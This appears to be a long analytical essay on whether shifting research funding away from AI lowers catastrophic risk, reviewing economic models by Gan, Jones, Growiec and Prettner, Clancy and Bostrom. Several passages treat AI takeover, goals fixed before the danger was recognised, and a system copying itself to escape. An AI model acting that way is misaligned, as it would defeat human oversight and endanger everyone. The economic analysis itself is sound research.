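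The model then lets the hazard depend on the speed of progress, raised to a power ζ. If society's safety policy stays the same, doubling the speed multiplies the total risk of passing through a given range of technology by 2^(ζ − 1). When ζ is 0, all the risk is state risk, and doubling the speed halves it. When ζ is 1, all the risk is step risk, and speed makes no difference. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk, perhaps because people run too many dangerous experiments at once to monitor them all.

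Faster technological growth may also reduce risk by making societies richer sooner. A poor society may reasonably accept a dangerous technology because it badly needs the income. As it grows richer, it gains less from extra income and has more to lose, so it spends more on safety. Risk may therefore rise and later fall as technology advances, and faster growth brings the safer period closer. A later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

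This is a good objection to stopping all technological progress, but a much weaker one to moving money out of AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly study what happens when all technologies accelerate together. Moving money from AI to vaccines would change the direction of research but might not slow technology as a whole. They note that supporting vaccines while discouraging work that helps people engineer pathogens may lower pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

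In one of their own examples, humanity is less likely to survive when the dangerous technology speeds up alone. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k over time t, and the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by (1 + t)^(−2), because safety tools improve at a rate that doesn't depend on k. Humanity's chance of survival is 26% if k is 0.25 and 14% if k is 0.5. If k is 1 or more, a catastrophe is certain. So faster AI is dangerous if safety depends mostly on the passing of time, as when legislators have to debate a law or researchers have to watch how a model behaves for months. It is less dangerous if better AI speeds up safety work as much as it speeds up everything else.

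The wealth argument also requires that people can still act on their preferences. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that the original result assumes humans are still in charge and can coordinate. If a powerful AI system's goals became fixed before anyone recognised the danger, a richer society might be unable to buy the safety it wanted.

Other dangers during a delay look small unless new technologies cause them. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, McAleese puts the total state risk from nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters and similar threats at about 0.003% a year, some 300 times smaller than the one-percentage-point reduction in risk he expects from a year of safety research. The chance of a catastrophe this century from engineered pandemics and other new technologies is about 8%, nearly as large as Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly, that 8% would add about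 0.08 percentage points a year, still far less than one point. But the risk may be concentrated in a few decades, and an AI system that remained under control might help people get through them.

### What different destinations achieve

Safety research is the obvious place to put the money if the aim is to lower AI risk. Bengio and colleagues, whom Gan cites, called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In Gan's scenario, if the company gave a third of its research computing to safety and left the customers' share unchanged, safety's share of all its computing would rise from 5% to about 18%. The table compares this change with others.

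| Change | Delay | Risk if full speed gives 75% | Risk if full speed gives 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 75% | 25% |
| Halve capability research and give its computing to customers | 4.1 months | 66% | 20% |
| Raise safety to 14.8%, paid for by customers | none | 58% | 16% |
| Give customers up to the same cost, with more safety work early | none | 51% | 14% |
| Give safety a third of research computing | 1.8 months | 47% | 12% |

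Gan doesn't report the results for halving capability research or for the one-third rule, but they follow from the same equations. The rule may look better than it should, because ethical use includes work on problems, such as bias, that may do little to prevent a loss of control.

At the starting shares, adding a unit of computing to safety research lowers the hazard about ten times as much as slowing capability research by removing a unit from it. Safety starts with a tenth of the computing that capability research has, so the same unit is a much larger percentage change. The ratio falls to about four when the safety share reaches 14.8%.

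Cutting safety research along with capability research barely changes catastrophic risk. If the company cut both by 1%, the reduction in risk from the slower pace would almost exactly offset the increase from the lost safety work. This is another reason to exempt safety grants from a cut meant to reduce risk.

Safety research may have a smaller advantage under public grants than these figures suggest. The model measures computing, but a university may have trouble hiring experienced safety researchers even with plenty of money. Universities also rarely have full access to the largest models. Even if a dollar added to safety research were worth half as much as the model implies, it would still reduce risk more than a dollar cut from capability research.

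Biosecurity doesn't depend on slowing AI, and language models may make it more urgent, since they could help people without specialist training make biological weapons. In a forecasting tournament that Clancy uses, forecasters with a record of accurate predictions gave a median 1.5% chance that, by 2050, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a period of five years or less. The median among subject experts was 8%. A catastrophe in the sense of d would have to be far larger than that 1% death toll.

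Ord estimates a one-in-thirty chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century, or about 0.033 percentage points a year if the risk is spread evenly. A programme that cut this risk by a tenth for ten years would reduce the probability of catastrophe by about 0.033 percentage points in total. The true figure could be far smaller, because the experts in the tournament gave extinction risks about 140 times higher than the other forecasters did.

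The best candidates for money moved from AI are projects that are hard to misuse, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that such monitoring reduces the danger from every risky biological experiment under way, so it doesn't need to grow with the number of laboratories. Research on how viruses become more infectious is less attractive, because the results could also help someone make a worse virus.

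Moving money from AI research to an unrelated field such as astronomy lowers catastrophic risk mainly by delaying AI. If ending an AI grant delays AI by only a few hours, spending the money on telescopes instead of safety research gives up most of the possible reduction in risk.

### Whether useful and harmful research can be separated

This all assumes that funders can tell safer research from more dangerous research. In an essay Clancy quotes, von Neumann wrote that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". His evidence was that military secrecy had kept secret science apart from open science for only perhaps five years at a time. He concluded that only ending all technological progress would reliably stop the harmful parts, and that industrial civilisation would never accept this.

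Philosopher Nick Bostrom's strategy of differential technological development can work even if the two lines of research later merge. It would be enough, for example, for safety researchers to learn how to control a system two years before anyone builds it. Von Neumann's half a decade would also be more than three times as long as the dangerous period in Gan's model.

His objection is stronger for AI than this suggests, though, because the same work can be both safety and capability research. Gan considers a regulator who must set the shares of computing without knowing how safety research works. When customers can use all the released computing, the regulator's choice could leave the risk up to 5.9 points higher than an informed choice would. Finding out whether safety work also speeds up capability research would eliminate that gap, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive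 would not reduce it.

A funder could favour work with little commercial use, such as independent tests for dangerous behaviour. But even tests tell developers what to improve.

### Rivalry between companies and countries

If one company slows down, the most advanced AI is delayed only until a rival catches up. Suppose the leading company is 12 months ahead. Slowing it by four months delays the most advanced systems by four months and cuts its lead to eight. Slowing it by 15 months delays them by only 12, and another company, which may be less careful, takes the lead. Slowing a company that is behind doesn't delay the most advanced systems, although it may make the leader more willing to spend time on testing.

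The same reasoning applies to countries. Britain could end all its public AI research without noticeably delaying the strongest American or Chinese models. The United States could cause a longer delay, but at some risk of China moving ahead. Gan's 12-month limit on delays accounts for that risk, but the model leaves out how a rival would respond. A rival might speed up because it sees a chance to win, or slow down because it no longer fears losing.

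Rivalry also weakens the argument that rich societies will choose safety. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft of Aschenbrenner's work, argued that fear of being conquered can drive even wealthy countries to fund dangerous technology. Nuclear weapons support this view, since rich countries built thousands of them.

If chip makers keep working during a pause, developers will have more computing power when it ends. McAleese worries that cheap, powerful computers would let many more groups build superintelligence, including some too small to have a safety team. But Gan notes that after an early pause, a company with more computing power would pass through the dangerous levels faster, so state risk would have less time to build up. The pause could then lower the risk even without new safety knowledge, provided faster progress doesn't make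 each step more dangerous.

### The 2026 calls to slow down, and the replies

In 2026, people at AI companies joined the calls for slower development. Gan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for using the extra time for safety research. The AI Futures Project proposed that companies reserve minimum shares of their computing for customers and for safety research that outsiders can see. It also proposed limiting which models a company may use to do its research and capping the risk it may run each month.

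These proposals address rivalry better than cuts to research grants do, because they could bind every leading company at once. The AI Futures Project's version also directs computing to safety, which produces most of the benefit in Gan's model. But the proposals work only if someone can check how companies use their computing. Anthropic's estimate of its safety share rests on rough labels for a single week, and an auditor could not enforce a one-third rule with such records.

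In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, to have independent auditors check this work, and to have a committee of each company's board oversee it. The accord doesn't require companies to devote any amount of computing to safety, so a company could comply without slowing down or doing more safety research.

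Opponents of slowing down often rely on Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* uses their work to argue that growth makes societies rich and capable enough to deal with new threats. The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) goes further, claiming that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions.

That claim goes beyond what the economists found. In a passage that 2PM itself quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster growth increases the risk from new experiments when the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments. They also say that their argument is not a case against regulating dangerous technologies. In their model, one of the main benefits of growth is that it brings strict regulation sooner. If voters and companies refused that regulation, much of the argument for speed would fail.

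A better objection to slowing AI development is that the extra time may be wasted. Critics can reasonably ask what safety researchers would do with another six months, who would pay them, and how anyone would know when it was safe to continue. Supporters of a slowdown who can answer those questions have a much stronger case than those who ask only for delay.

### How large d might be

Gan's equations give a rough value of d for small cuts. The table shows the effect of cutting capability research by 1% throughout the 18-month period.

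| Assumption | Change in risk if full speed gives 75% | Change in risk if full speed gives 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research continues and learns as fast as Gan assumes | falls by 0.12 points | falls by 0.07 points |
| Safety research is also cut by 1% | almost none | almost none |
| The extra time produces no safety knowledge | rises by 0.04 points | rises by 0.02 points |

After replacement, ending the NSF's AI grants would cut AI research by about 0.8% to 2.4%. If a university dollar contributed as much to the largest models as a company dollar, d would lie between about −0.09 and 0.28 percentage points, where a positive d is a fall in risk. Most of these grants pay for open research that has little to do with the largest models, so a fifth of that effect seems a more reasonable guess. That puts d between about −0.02 and 0.06 percentage points (−0.0002 and 0.0006 as a probability).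 McAleese guesses that a year of delay lowers risk by one point, so the delay of 1.5 to 4.5 days estimated earlier would lower it by 0.004 to 0.012 points, which is within this range.

The range doesn't cover every possibility. The value would be closer to zero if dangerous AI were much further away than Gan's scenario implies, because one small cut now would have little effect by then. It could also be more negative if a less careful rival gained the lead.

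A 3% levy on company AI spending would lower the risk by about 0.2 to 0.3 points if companies didn't cut safety research and that research progressed as fast as Gan assumes. If the government spent some of the revenue on safety research, that could easily lower the risk by more than the slowdown would.

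## Models that weigh lost growth against lower risk

To compare lost research with a fall in the probability of catastrophe, d, an analyst has to multiply d by V, the dollar value of avoiding a catastrophe. Economists usually calculate V from the value of a statistical life, which governments already use when they regulate roads and air pollution.

### Pricing a small chance of catastrophe

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, and that amount is called the value of a statistical life. It is a price for small changes in risk, and hardly anyone would accept it in exchange for certain death.

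Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to find this price. Researchers can ask people what they would pay, or observe choices such as buying bicycle helmets or demanding higher wages for dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wages. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

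At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so lowering the chance that they all die by 0.001 percentage points (1 in 100,000) is worth $34 billion. If everyone on Earth were valued at the American figure, V would be about $80 quadrillion. If each country valued lives in proportion to its average income, V would be roughly $16 quadrillion, but a life in a poor country would count for less than a life in a rich one.

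This method works only when d is small. Avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's output per person, and people facing much larger risks could not afford to pay proportionally more. The changes in risk that research budgets can cause are small enough to avoid this problem. But the price covers only deaths, while V also includes a permanent loss of human control that people might survive, and wage studies cannot put a price on that loss.

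### How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Charles Jones of Stanford asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. (He is not the Jones of Jones and Summers.) In his model, consumption grows at a rate g in each year that society uses advanced AI, but each of those years also brings a probability δ that everyone dies. Society chooses how many years to use it.

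A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual government figures, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and the yearly risk of extinction is 1%. One more year of AI then costs 1% of six years' consumption, or 6%, and gains 10%, so it is worth having. If the risk is 2%, the cost is 12% and people should stop at once. In general, they should continue until

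v(c) = g / δ

where c is consumption and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times consumption.

How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The table shows Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1%. The last column, derived from his formulas, gives the largest risk worth taking for unlimited consumption.

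| γ | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted | Most risk worth taking for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | anything below 100% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 8% |

The limits in the last column exist because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. If γ is 2 and people's wellbeing today is 6, unlimited consumption can raise it only to 7. That gain isn't worth more than a one-in-seven chance of losing everything.

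Growiec and Prettner report in *The Economics of p(doom)* that most estimates of γ are above 1. As countries have become richer, health has taken a growing share of both research and overall spending, which Clancy cites as another sign that extra consumption loses value fairly quickly. But these studies concern choices people make about their own money and health. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that nobody knows whether the same number describes how humanity should treat its own extinction.

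Jones finds that life-saving discoveries can make large risks acceptable even when γ is 2 or more, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. For example, someone with 40 years left who cares only about how long she lives would accept up to a 50% risk of dying for a treatment that gave her 80 years. If she discounted future years at 3%, she would accept only 23%. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI would mainly cure diseases or mainly produce more goods.

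The yearly risk is the weakest part of the model. Jones calls his values of 1% and 2% "completely made up", yet people with a γ of 1 should use AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and not at all if it is 2%.

The model also gives little support for merely slowing AI down. Its risk is what the last section called step risk, because it depends on how much AI people use and not on how long they take. In this model, moving research money lowers the risk only if people end up stopping at a less advanced stage.

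### How much to spend on lowering the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP, the country's total output) by limiting economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be sensible.

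The comparison is suggestive but imprecise. Jones himself says there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. People also gave up that output and still suffered 1.3 million deaths, so their response in a frightening year doesn't show how much they would give up to remove a risk entirely.

Jones's second starting point is that the average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. If the danger lies within the next 20 years, that comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output per person. This amount would be right only if the spending removed the whole risk, so Jones builds a model in which spending removes part of the risk.

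In the model, people give up a share s of their income for a period of about ten years and then face a single chance of extinction. The best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × L

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk that remains, and L is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million, L is about 180. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1%, the right side is 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of their income on safety.

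In Jones's fuller baseline, the risk is 1%, money can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, none of which placed any value on future generations. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile in 65% of them, and spending nothing was best in 33%.

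These results appear to contain a mistake in the units, at least in the March 2025 version. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP. By Jones's own valuation, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth only about 40% of one year's GDP, so people would be paying roughly four times what that reduction is worth. The mistake seems to arise because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one.

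Counting all ten years reduces optimal spending in the baseline to zero, and would probably do the same in most of the simulations, where the risk never exceeds 2%. But Jones's conclusion would still hold if the risk were greater. With his other baseline values unchanged, a risk of 2.6% would justify spending 1% of GDP a year, and a risk of 5% would justify about 8%. In a survey he cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

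The assumption about how much spending lowers the risk is even more uncertain. Jones assumes that the first dollars lower it at a rate of about 0.35 percentage points per $29 trillion, a year's GDP. Shulman and Thornley think that spending $400 billion on preventing AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war would lower the total risk by at least 0.1 points, about 20 times as much per dollar. Neither figure comes from a measurement, but if Shulman and Thornley are right, even a 1% risk justifies a lot of spending.

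Safety research also could not absorb such sums quickly without driving up salaries. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, close to the total that technology companies were set to spend on AI in 2025. Jones's framework is more useful for deciding where the next few billion dollars should go. He ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research, a levy of the kind discussed earlier.

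### Growiec and Prettner's tolerable risk

Growiec and Prettner consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. If humans keep making the important decisions, they limit economic growth to 1.75% a year. If AI takes over those decisions, either its goals suit humanity and consumption grows much faster forever, or they don't and everyone dies immediately.

Let W₀ be total future welfare without a takeover and W₁ be total welfare after a successful one, with later years discounted in both. The takeover is worth the gamble when the chance of extinction is below

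p = 1 − W₀ / W₁

Growiec and Prettner's main result is a tolerable risk of 0.28%, assuming the takeover raises growth to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and γ is 1.5. (One passage of the paper has 0.0028%, but the table and discussion give 0.28%.) The tolerable risk is 45% if γ is 1 and about 0.001% if γ is 2.

Growiec and Prettner also consider later extinction, for example because an AI system's goals drift away from what people need. If extinction were certain to follow the takeover, their planner would accept the takeover only if extinction came at least 196 years later. If the chance of immediate extinction were 0.003%, the planner would accept a further chance of up to 1.2% that everyone died after 50 years.

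The 0.28% is surprisingly far below Jones's results, given that the two models use the same kind of utility function. With γ at 2, Jones's formulas allow a risk of up to 14% for unlimited consumption, while Growiec and Prettner's planner refuses almost any risk. The difference comes from the starting value of consumption, which gets little attention in Growiec and Prettner's paper. They measure consumption relative to the minimum a person needs to survive, and their published results match a starting value of 47,000. That is presumably today's yearly consumption in dollars, which would mean that a person can survive on one dollar a year.

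At that starting point, wellbeing is already within half a per cent of its ceiling, so even unlimited wealth would add almost nothing. The model also implies that a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones's figure is six times, based on the prices that American agencies use.

A starting value of 16 would match Jones's figure and put the survival minimum at about $3,000 a year. With everything else unchanged, the tolerable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%, which is within the range of 10% to 25% that Growiec and Prettner report from several heads of AI companies. These numbers make Growiec and Prettner's argument against building such a system much weaker, though someone who believes the higher estimates should still oppose building it.

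They also calculate what people would pay to remove the risk if nobody could stop AI. With γ at 1, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, people would permanently give up 87.5% of their consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because when consumption grows by 30% a year, giving up that much sets people back by only about seven years. The starting value also matters much less when γ is 1, because wellbeing then has no ceiling.

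Growiec and Prettner incorrectly say that people should pay at least 10% of consumption even on the estimate of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the danger below 0.01%. Their calculation assumes that AI has already taken over, followed by a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction later. The combined risk is about 2%, roughly 200 times LeCun's figure.

The model has only two options, to build the technology or never to build it. A funder who moves a few billion dollars out of AI research isn't choosing between them, so they can't use the tolerable risk, whether 0.28% or 16%, to decide whether to move the money. The model is more useful for judging a permanent ban.

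### Clancy's model of dangerous biology

Clancy studies a case closer to a research budget, in which a philanthropist's grants make science as a whole more productive. People become richer and healthier sooner, but small groups also learn sooner how to engineer deadly viruses. Once they learn how, the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe jumps to a higher level, beginning a period Clancy calls the "time of perils".

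In simplified form, faster science is worthwhile when

B > D + xF

B is the gain in income and health, D is the expected harm from disasters that civilisation survives, x is the added probability that civilisation ends, and F is the value of the long-run future. B, D and F are measured in years of current human welfare.

If x is zero, Clancy finds that science remains worthwhile as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15% of the population a year. That is some 12 million deaths a year, more than all the deaths countries have recorded from COVID-19. The forecasts Clancy uses are substantially lower, so the ordinary benefits of science outweigh even frequent and terrible pandemics.

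The possible end of civilisation makes the answer much less clear. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, the subject experts expected far more danger than the superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply 20 times as many deaths a year as the superforecasters' forecasts, in addition to the 140-fold gap in extinction risk.

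In one version of the model, using the experts' forecasts, faster science is a bad idea if the future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. Replacing only the experts' estimate of extinction risk with the superforecasters' lower one would raise that threshold to about 14,000 years. Someone who cares moderately about the distant future should therefore oppose faster science if the experts are right and support it if the superforecasters are.

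Clancy leans toward the superforecasters. Most of the experts have no comparable forecasting record, and some may have entered the field because they were already worried. But the superforecasters' record covers short-term questions, nobody has a record of predicting extinction, and the tournament's prizes for accuracy cover only events up to 2030. The two groups were much closer on lesser disasters, with medians of 4% and 10.25% for an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100. Most of their disagreement is about whether such a disaster could kill everyone.

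The same kind of disagreement exists about AI. Growiec and Prettner report that superforecasters put the risk from AI at 0.38%, less than a tenth of the median in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. If the superforecasters are right, any estimate of d that starts from a high risk, as Gan's does, would be much smaller.

The finding that ordinary disasters are unlikely to outweigh the benefits of research also applies to AI. If the worst that AI could do were to help criminals and cause expensive accidents, catastrophic risk would be a poor reason to cut its funding. The 0.15% figure doesn't apply, because it comes from weighing the benefits of all science against the dangers of one part of biology, and AI research has different benefits, dangers and funders.

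Clancy's model also gives a reason for caution about moving money from AI to biology. He suggests that advanced AI might one day provide defences against engineered viruses. Speeding up biology would then be harmful if it gave terrorists new weapons before those defences existed. Moving money from AI to general biology could both speed up the weapons and delay the defences. Defensive work such as wastewater monitoring doesn't have this problem.

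### What people lose by waiting

If advanced AI would save lives, delaying it would mean more deaths. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%.

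The 97% figure is based on average life expectancy, and Bostrom's other models include more of what matters to people. In one, society can wait while safety research lowers the risk, and the optimal delay is usually less than ten years. The delay is longer when the risk is high and safety research makes fairly slow but steady progress, because each extra year still lowers the risk by some amount. A 3% discount rate also lengthens the delay, because the centuries of extra life count for less.

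In that model, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about (1 − p)m, where p is the present risk from AI and m is the yearly chance of dying from something else. If m is constant and people live another 40 years on average, m is 2.5%. If p is 20%, a year of waiting then has to lower that risk by more than about 2 percentage points.

That overstates the harm of short delays. Most people die in old age, and 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, a year's wait is justified if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.6 percentage points. The estimates of safety progress described earlier fall on both sides of these limits. The AI Futures Project's figure of 35 points for a year of stricter safety would clearly justify waiting. McAleese's guess of one point a year, from a starting risk of 50%, would justify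 it at the actual death rate but not at 2.5%.

If superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, the delay of 1.5 to 4.5 days from ending the NSF's AI grants would mean roughly 250,000 to 770,000 more deaths. This is an upper limit, since new treatments take time to test and no medicine prevents every death. Even so, a delay with no safety benefit could do serious harm.

Bostrom often favours developing AI quickly and then pausing briefly before releasing it fully. This gives safety researchers time with the actual system, but developers must be able and willing to stop at the right moment. A funder who doubts they will has more reason to slow them down earlier.

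The mathematician Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls arguments for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and counts Bostrom's paper among them. A more specific objection is that a few companies would be taking this risk for everyone, whereas a heart patient consents to her own operation. Extinction is also worse than the same number of separate deaths, because when individuals die, their children and communities carry on. Growiec and Prettner note that people may reasonably fear a shared risk more for this reason. Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive and leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

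### Adopting AI gradually

Society can also adopt a new technology gradually. Jones reports that Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show, in a 2024 paper on regulating transformative technologies, that delaying adoption can be best when the harm is irreversible.

Suppose a technology would bring benefits of 10 a year for 20 years if it is safe, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous and causes a permanent loss of 500. Adopting it now has an expected value of 130. If researchers can find out within a year whether it is dangerous, waiting has an expected value of 171, because people lose one year of benefits but avoid the disaster. If people could instead undo the harm, so that the loss was only 5, adopting it immediately would have an expected value of 179.5, and there would be no reason to wait.

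Sometimes people can learn about the danger only by using the technology. If they first tried it in a tenth of the economy, and the benefits and losses were a tenth as large, the expected value would be about 167, which is less than that of waiting for free information but much more than that of adopting it everywhere at once. Guerreiro and colleagues' proposal for limited trials follows a similar logic.

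This is a stronger argument for controlling how companies release AI than for cutting research. In the example, waiting is worthwhile only if the tests continue, which a budget cut could prevent. The example also depends on the trial being small enough to survive if it goes wrong. With an AI system that could copy itself and escape, a trial in a tenth of the economy might be as dangerous as full release.

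### Whether to count future generations

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later lives. People who give those later lives great weight are often called longtermists. In Jones's model of growth and extinction, the number of future people makes no difference to the decision, because they gain from faster growth in the same proportion as they lose from extinction.

Counting future people adds a lot to the value of lowering extinction risk but very little to the estimated loss from a short delay. Someone who would be born in 2200 would hardly notice if AI had arrived a week later, but she would never live at all if humanity had died out. Counting future people therefore strengthens the case for moving the money if slowing AI makes it safer, and the case against if slowing AI makes it more dangerous.

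Much of this depends on the discount rate, which determines how much future generations count even if no one mentions them. At 3%, a future in which welfare stays at today's level forever is worth 33 years of current welfare. At 1% it is worth 100 years, which equals Clancy's limit with the experts' forecasts. At 0.2%, the lowest rate that Growiec and Prettner use, it is worth 500 years, and at zero it is infinite. An analyst who chooses 3% because it is the usual rate for roads is therefore giving people living a century from now about a twentieth of the weight of people alive today.

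Longtermists argue that a person's date of birth shouldn't affect how much her life matters, and that there could be an enormous number of future people. Many others don't accept that it is a great loss if someone never exists, because no one suffers the loss. Shulman and Thornley leave this dispute open, but object that the longtermist argument justifies too much. If the loss were almost infinite, even a minuscule reduction in risk would be worth imposing extreme sacrifices on people today.

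One of their examples is a government that tries to slow technologies posing even very small risks by paying researchers large salaries to do something else. Such a government might also have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for its policies, and they expect voters to remove it from office. This is an objection to moving researchers at any price, not to a transfer whose benefits to living people exceed its cost.

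Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and estimate that Americans have about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade. They apply cost-benefit analysis to a $400 billion programme.

1. The programme lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.
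2. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
3. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million each, the lowest figure in the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces the value to $646 billion.

The programme is therefore worth its cost even without counting benefits to people in other countries. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits would still exceed the cost without counting future generations. Under assumptions the paper treats as more realistic, including a fall in risk of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

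The 0.1 points is their judgement, and the rest of the calculation depends on it. The programme is also mostly about pandemics. AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion, so the calculation doesn't show that AI spending would pass the test by itself. On the same conservative assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0016 points.

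Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would lower the risk of extinction by almost as much as a longtermist one. This is plausible while governments leave cheap precautions unfunded, because both policies would start with those. The difference would grow once governments had paid for them. A longtermist might then want underground refuges so that survivors could rebuild civilisation, though these would do little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund such projects only as far as voters were willing to pay for them.

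Longtermists and people who count only those now living will usually agree about a modest transfer from AI research to safety research, because the loss is small and living people share in the benefit. They are more likely to disagree about a long pause. A longtermist could accept a delay of decades for a small reduction in risk, while someone who counts only living people would have to weigh that reduction against the many who would die before AI could help them.

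## A worked example: moving one billion dollars

Suppose the US government moves $1 billion from AI grants to an unrelated field, such as astronomy, for one year. That is slightly more than the NSF's whole AI budget, so the government would have to end all of those grants and cut a few at another agency. The inputs in this example are illustrative, and the table compares each one with the evidence.

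| Input | Illustrative value | How it compares with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| b, value of a dollar in the receiving field | 5 | near the bottom of the range of 4 to 10 for civilian public research |
| k, share of that value lost in the move | 0.3 | between a modest transfer (0.13) and a large, hurried one (0.53) |
| f, share of the cut that nobody replaces | 0.3 | below the 0.5 to 0.8 that seems plausible for academic AI grants |
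| a, value of a dollar of AI research | 5, then 20 | no direct estimate exists, and 5 treats AI like other research |
| V, value of avoiding a catastrophe | $3.4 quadrillion | 340 million American lives at $10 million each |

### The sum without risk

The receiving field produces 0.7 × 5, or $3.5 billion of value. Other funders replace 70% of the cut, so AI research loses $0.3 billion. If a is 5, that research would have been worth $1.5 billion, and the shift gains $2.0 billion. If a is 20, it would have been worth $6 billion, and the shift loses $2.5 billion.

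The low value of f makes the shift look better than it probably is. With f at 0.65, the middle of the plausible range, the gain shrinks to $0.25 billion when a is 5, and the loss grows to $9.5 billion when a is 20.

The gain also depends on where companies get the $0.7 billion of replacement money. If they would otherwise have paid it to shareholders, and a dollar to a shareholder is worth a dollar, the gain falls from $2.0 billion to $1.3 billion. If they take it from their own AI projects, f is actually 1, and the shift loses $1.5 billion even when a is only 5.

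When the shift loses $2.5 billion, it is worthwhile only if it reduces risk by more than about 7 in 10 million ($2.5 billion divided by $3.4 quadrillion).

### How long the cut would delay AI

Whether the cut could lower the risk that much depends on its size relative to all AI research. Spending on AI research must be far less than the $300 billion that technology companies were set to spend on AI in 2025. That sum would be nearly a third of all American research and development, which the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* puts at an estimated $993 billion for 2024.

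The bottom of the earlier guess for company AI research, $30 billion to $100 billion, now looks too low. American companies performed $37.0 billion of AI research and development in 2022, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that OpenAI alone spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion the year before.

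Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If everyone else spent as much on research per unit of computing as OpenAI does, the world's total research spending on AI would be roughly $130 billion to $190 billion. The true total is probably lower, because many other users mainly run finished models, so this example uses $100 billion a year.

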